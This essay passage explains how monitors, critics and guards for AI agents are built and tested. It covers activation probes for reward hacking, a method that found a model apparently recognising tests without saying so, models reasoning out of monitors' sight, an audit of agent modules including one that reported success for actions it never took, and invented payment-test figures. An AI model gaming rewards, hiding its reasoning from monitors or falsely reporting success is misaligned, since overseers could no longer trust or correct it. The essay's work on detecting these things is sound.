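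A person reviewing a model's draft can spot a ban on pouring fairly easily because it is written down, but a missing rule is harder to notice because the reviewer has to think of the danger first. The rules also need review after the guard is in use, the sort of upkeep that XCON needed, because folders move and tools gain new commands.

Training a classifier avoids writing formal conditions, but someone still has to translate the intended limits into a written constitution, and a vague phrase in it can lead to inconsistent training examples. To correct the classifier, developers have to change the examples, retrain it, and check that it has not become worse at something else.

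### Monitors that read internal activity

The linear probe detects dangerous subjects. Other monitors check inside the model for signs of misconduct, which may not show in its words. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job, much as H59 did in EURISKO. The researchers found an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and can be used to detect it while the model is working. A guard needs this early detection because an alarm raised after the agent has deleted files can help an investigator but can't prevent the deletion.

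A probe can find only what someone has trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a more open-ended method. One language model turns a set of activations into a short description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. However, the training does not directly require descriptions to be true, and the researchers used other methods to confirm what they found.

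Simpler tools may be enough for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, to detect harmful text. The neurons needed no extra training and generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more work into monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes as it reasons, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent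 to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors.

Even a reliable monitor of this kind would have the blind spot of Minsky's B-brain. Suppose an employee types 4471 instead of 4417, and the agent sets out to delete the wrong customer's folder. The agent is following its instructions and hiding nothing, so its internal activity would look much the same if the number were right. A simple rule that checks whether the account is still open would stop the deletion.

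## Testing whether a named module does any work

A rule that checks whether an account is open can stop a wrong deletion only if the agent's command passes through it. The rule can appear in both the documentation and the code without affecting anything the agent does. A good name makes this easy to miss, because people tend to assume that a component called a critic criticises.

### The renaming test

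In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott attacked the habit of giving procedures names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". In his view, a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and is the person most likely to be misled. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

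*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same problem, repeats another of his examples. A program stores the idea that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 doesn't change how the program runs, but IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) no longer looks like knowledge about minds. If the other names were changed too, a reader could not tell whether the line concerned happiness or hamburgers, because the meaning came from the reader's knowledge of the English words.

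Some of the parts described earlier pass this test easily. If NOAH's Resolve Conflicts were called G0051, it would still put conflicting steps in a safe order. FAILSAFE-2's censors would still shorten its searches on blocks problems under another name. Minsky's censors do worse because he had no working example to measure.

With a language model, renaming can change the behaviour as well as the reader's impression, because the names are part of the model's input. GPT-4, for example, solved far fewer blocks problems when the actions had disguised names. The heading "safety critic" at the top of a prompt might change the reply even if the instructions below it had no effect. A tester could check this by keeping the heading and deleting the instructions.

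Tests can also have wishful names that describe a broader skill than they measure. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes headlines announcing that computers read better than people, after programs beat human scores on tests named for reading comprehension. The tests covered only a narrow part of that skill, and programs could often pass them using statistical shortcuts.

A critic's own comments need the same caution. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the reasoning a language model writes out helps it compute an answer but does not faithfully explain how it reached that answer. A comment such as "I compared every amount with its invoice" is therefore weak evidence that the model made the comparison.

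### What a shared vocabulary hides

Renaming one loop does little to change a vocabulary that a whole field shares. A graduate of MIT's AI laboratory who later became a social scientist has described how hard it was in the 1980s to think outside AI's terms. "Planning" had a narrow technical meaning, building a symbolic structure and then carrying it out like a program, and a very broad one that covered any orderly behaviour. Researchers slid from one to the other without noticing. If someone objected that people wash dishes without first building such a structure, colleagues thought they were claiming that dishwashing has no order at all. Colleagues could also describe almost any new program as a planner, so a real alternative did not look new.

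The blocks world also tacitly assumed that the program's symbol A automatically referred to block A, so nobody had to explain how a robot would keep track of which block was which. The graduate wrote a program meant as an alternative to conventional planning, and realised only later that it relied on the same assumption.

This is one person's recollection, so it doesn't show how many researchers had the same difficulty. But people can stretch the word "critic" in the same way. If a team calls any second opinion a critic, it may not think to check whether that opinion ever changes an answer.

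### An audit of 25 modules

In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, examined an agent system that surrounded a language model with 25 modules. The modules had names such as theory of mind, self-awareness and causal reasoning. For each one, the auditors asked four questions:

1. What does the module compute?
2. Is that a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple heuristic under a grander name, an unfinished stub, or something that lacks the defining operation of the thing it is named after?
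3. Does the result reach any output?
4. What side effects does the module have?

For the third question, they counted a result only if it changed the program's control flow (which steps it takes next) or the content it returned. A mood score in a log file would not count unless another part of the program read the log and acted differently. Decoration, such as the tag "[FIRM]" that one module put in front of text, did not count either.

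Eighteen of the 25 modules produced nothing that reached any production output. None of the other seven influenced control flow. Four supplied only decoration or unused data, one did a real computation but discarded most of it, and one could report success for actions it had not carried out. The last computed seven intermediate results, then called the language model without using them.

The self-awareness module measured hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up, by counting keywords. It set its uncertainty value at random. Another module took its name from global workspace theory, in which the contents of the mind compete for attention. It returned the same "consciousness score" for 200 different contents. A filter that should have passed emergency signals to a "constitution check" never triggered it.

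Chen and colleagues then ran experiments on 11 of the modules and one from a second system, after fixing 61 criteria in advance. The results confirmed 53 criteria, contradicted five and partly settled two. The remaining one proved to be ambiguously worded. Most of the criteria predicted defects, so "confirmed" usually means that a module had the defect the auditors expected. The results confirmed all six predictions about the causal reasoning module, including that it would do no better than chance at telling cause from effect.

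Two modules worked after repairs, which suggests that the auditors did not simply condemn everything. One was a planner that had solved 1 of 36 tasks. Fixing four faults, which the auditors had predicted would be enough, raised this to 23, and fixing a fifth raised it to all 36. Both the builders and the auditors called the module a "least-action planner", but its search ignored the quantity called "action" before and after the repairs, so it solved every task without doing what its name described.

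The module from the second system shows how a check can pass a test on its own but have no effect in the live program. The module scored how far a system's parts acted as an integrated whole, and a separate check compared the score with what chance would produce. Run alone, the check correctly found no integration in random noise. In the live program, a lookup table listed only two of the four possible data sources. The source the program selected was missing from the table, so the check never ran, and the program classified noise as integrated.

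The audit covers one main repository and one module of another, so it gives no estimate of how common such modules are. Language-model agents read the code first, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether independent auditors would reach the same verdicts. The experiments contradicted none of the verdicts they tested, but 14 of the 25 verdicts are based only on reading the code.

### Testing a critic in place

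The audit's third question suggests an experiment for any critic. The tester runs the whole system on the same cases several times, changing only the critic:

- Leave the critic as it is.
- Remove it.
- Replace its verdict with a constant, such as "accept".
- Shuffle its verdicts among the cases, so that it rejects just as many but at random.

Some of the cases should contain known faults. The tester then counts the decisions that differ from one run to the next.

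Holding the critic's verdict constant is often a cleaner test than removing the critic. Removing a language-model critic also removes its comments from the generator's prompt, which might change the next draft for reasons unrelated to the verdict. Shuffling the verdicts tests whether a generator does better simply because it had to try again. If random rejections help as much as real ones, the critic's judgement adds nothing. Chen and colleagues made a similar substitution in the second module they repaired. Before the repair, replacing its computed state with a random one left the error the same to four decimal places.

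A score for the whole system cannot replace these comparisons. MYCIN's evaluators rated complete prescriptions, so their results could not show which rules had contributed.

Removing a module can change a program's output even if the module does nothing useful. One of the audited modules, a memory, kept resetting the random-number generator that the entire program shared. Removing it would change what other modules did, although its own retrieval was no better than chance. The tester therefore has to check that the critic improves decisions.

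### An example with 200 planted faults

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices. A critic reviews each payment, then the payment system runs its own checks, and either can stop the payment. A tester collects 400 correct payments, leaves 200 unchanged and plants one fault in each of the other 200, with 50 faults of each of four kinds. These invented results show how many faulty payments the critic and the payment system each reject, and how many the company stops with and without the critic.

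| Planted fault | Critic rejects | Payment system rejects | Stopped with critic | Stopped without critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount differs from invoice | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Invoice already paid | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong digit in account number | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Manager's approval missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 90 | 140 | 90 |

The critic rejects 120 of the 200 faulty payments (60%), but the payment system would have stopped 70 of those anyway. Removing the critic lets only 50 more faulty payments through, all with the wrong amount.

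The critic also rejects 10 of the 200 correct payments. It therefore changes 60 decisions, improving 50 and worsening 10. The next table compares the critic with its replacements.

| Critic's verdict | Faulty payments stopped (of 200) | Correct payments stopped (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 140 | 10 |
| Always "accept" | 90 | 0 |
| Shuffled | About 126 | About 65 |
| Always "reject" | 200 | 200 |

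The critic rejected 130 of the 400 payments. Shuffling spreads these rejections evenly, so about 65 fall on correct payments. About 36 fall by chance on the 110 faulty payments that the payment system misses, which brings the total number of faulty payments stopped to 126. If the test included no correct payments, shuffling would spread the critic's 120 rejections of faulty payments across all 200 faulty payments. The company would then stop about 156 faulty payments, so the shuffled critic would look better than the real one, and a critic that rejected everything would look best.

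The results for missing approvals need a closer look. The critic may never receive the approval records, in which case better instructions will not help. The tester can add the records to the critic's input and rerun those 50 cases.

The repeated invoices show a weakness in testing a module by removing it. Removing the critic makes no difference to them while the payment system's own check works, but if that check failed, the critic would catch all 50. To measure the critic's value as a backup, the tester has to switch off the payment system's check as well.

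Even a perfect score on 50 cases leaves some doubt. A critic that misses 6% of wrong amounts would still catch all 50 about one time in twenty. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, especially if the critic and the agent share false beliefs. It helps to include mistakes the agent has made.

### Why ordinary use says little about a censor

When a critic rejects a payment, there is a rejected payment to examine, but a successful censor of the kind Minsky described leaves nothing to record. An empty log could therefore mean that the censor is working, that the dangerous situation never arose, or that the censor is disconnected. For example, the audited filter that never triggered its constitution check would have left the same empty log as a month without emergencies.

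The tester therefore has to create the situation in which the censor should act. If the censor is meant to stop the blocks program from putting B on C while C is still on A, the tester should start the program with C on A, perhaps 100 times with the censor on and 100 times with it off. If the program puts B on C in 40 runs without the censor and in none with it, the censor is preventing the mistake. If the program never makes the move in either set, the test doesn't show whether the censor works, because the program avoids the mistake even without it.

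Guards can go untested for the same reason. AgentSpec's rule against deleting sensitive files had nothing to stop because the agent never tried to delete any. Testers could send a deletion command straight to the guard in a copy of the system that holds only worthless files. This would test the rule even if the agent never tried to delete a file.

Testers also need to include good candidates that a censor might wrongly block. A single spectrum from a known peroxide would have revealed DENDRAL's ban on bonds between two oxygen atoms, but no number of ketone spectra would have.
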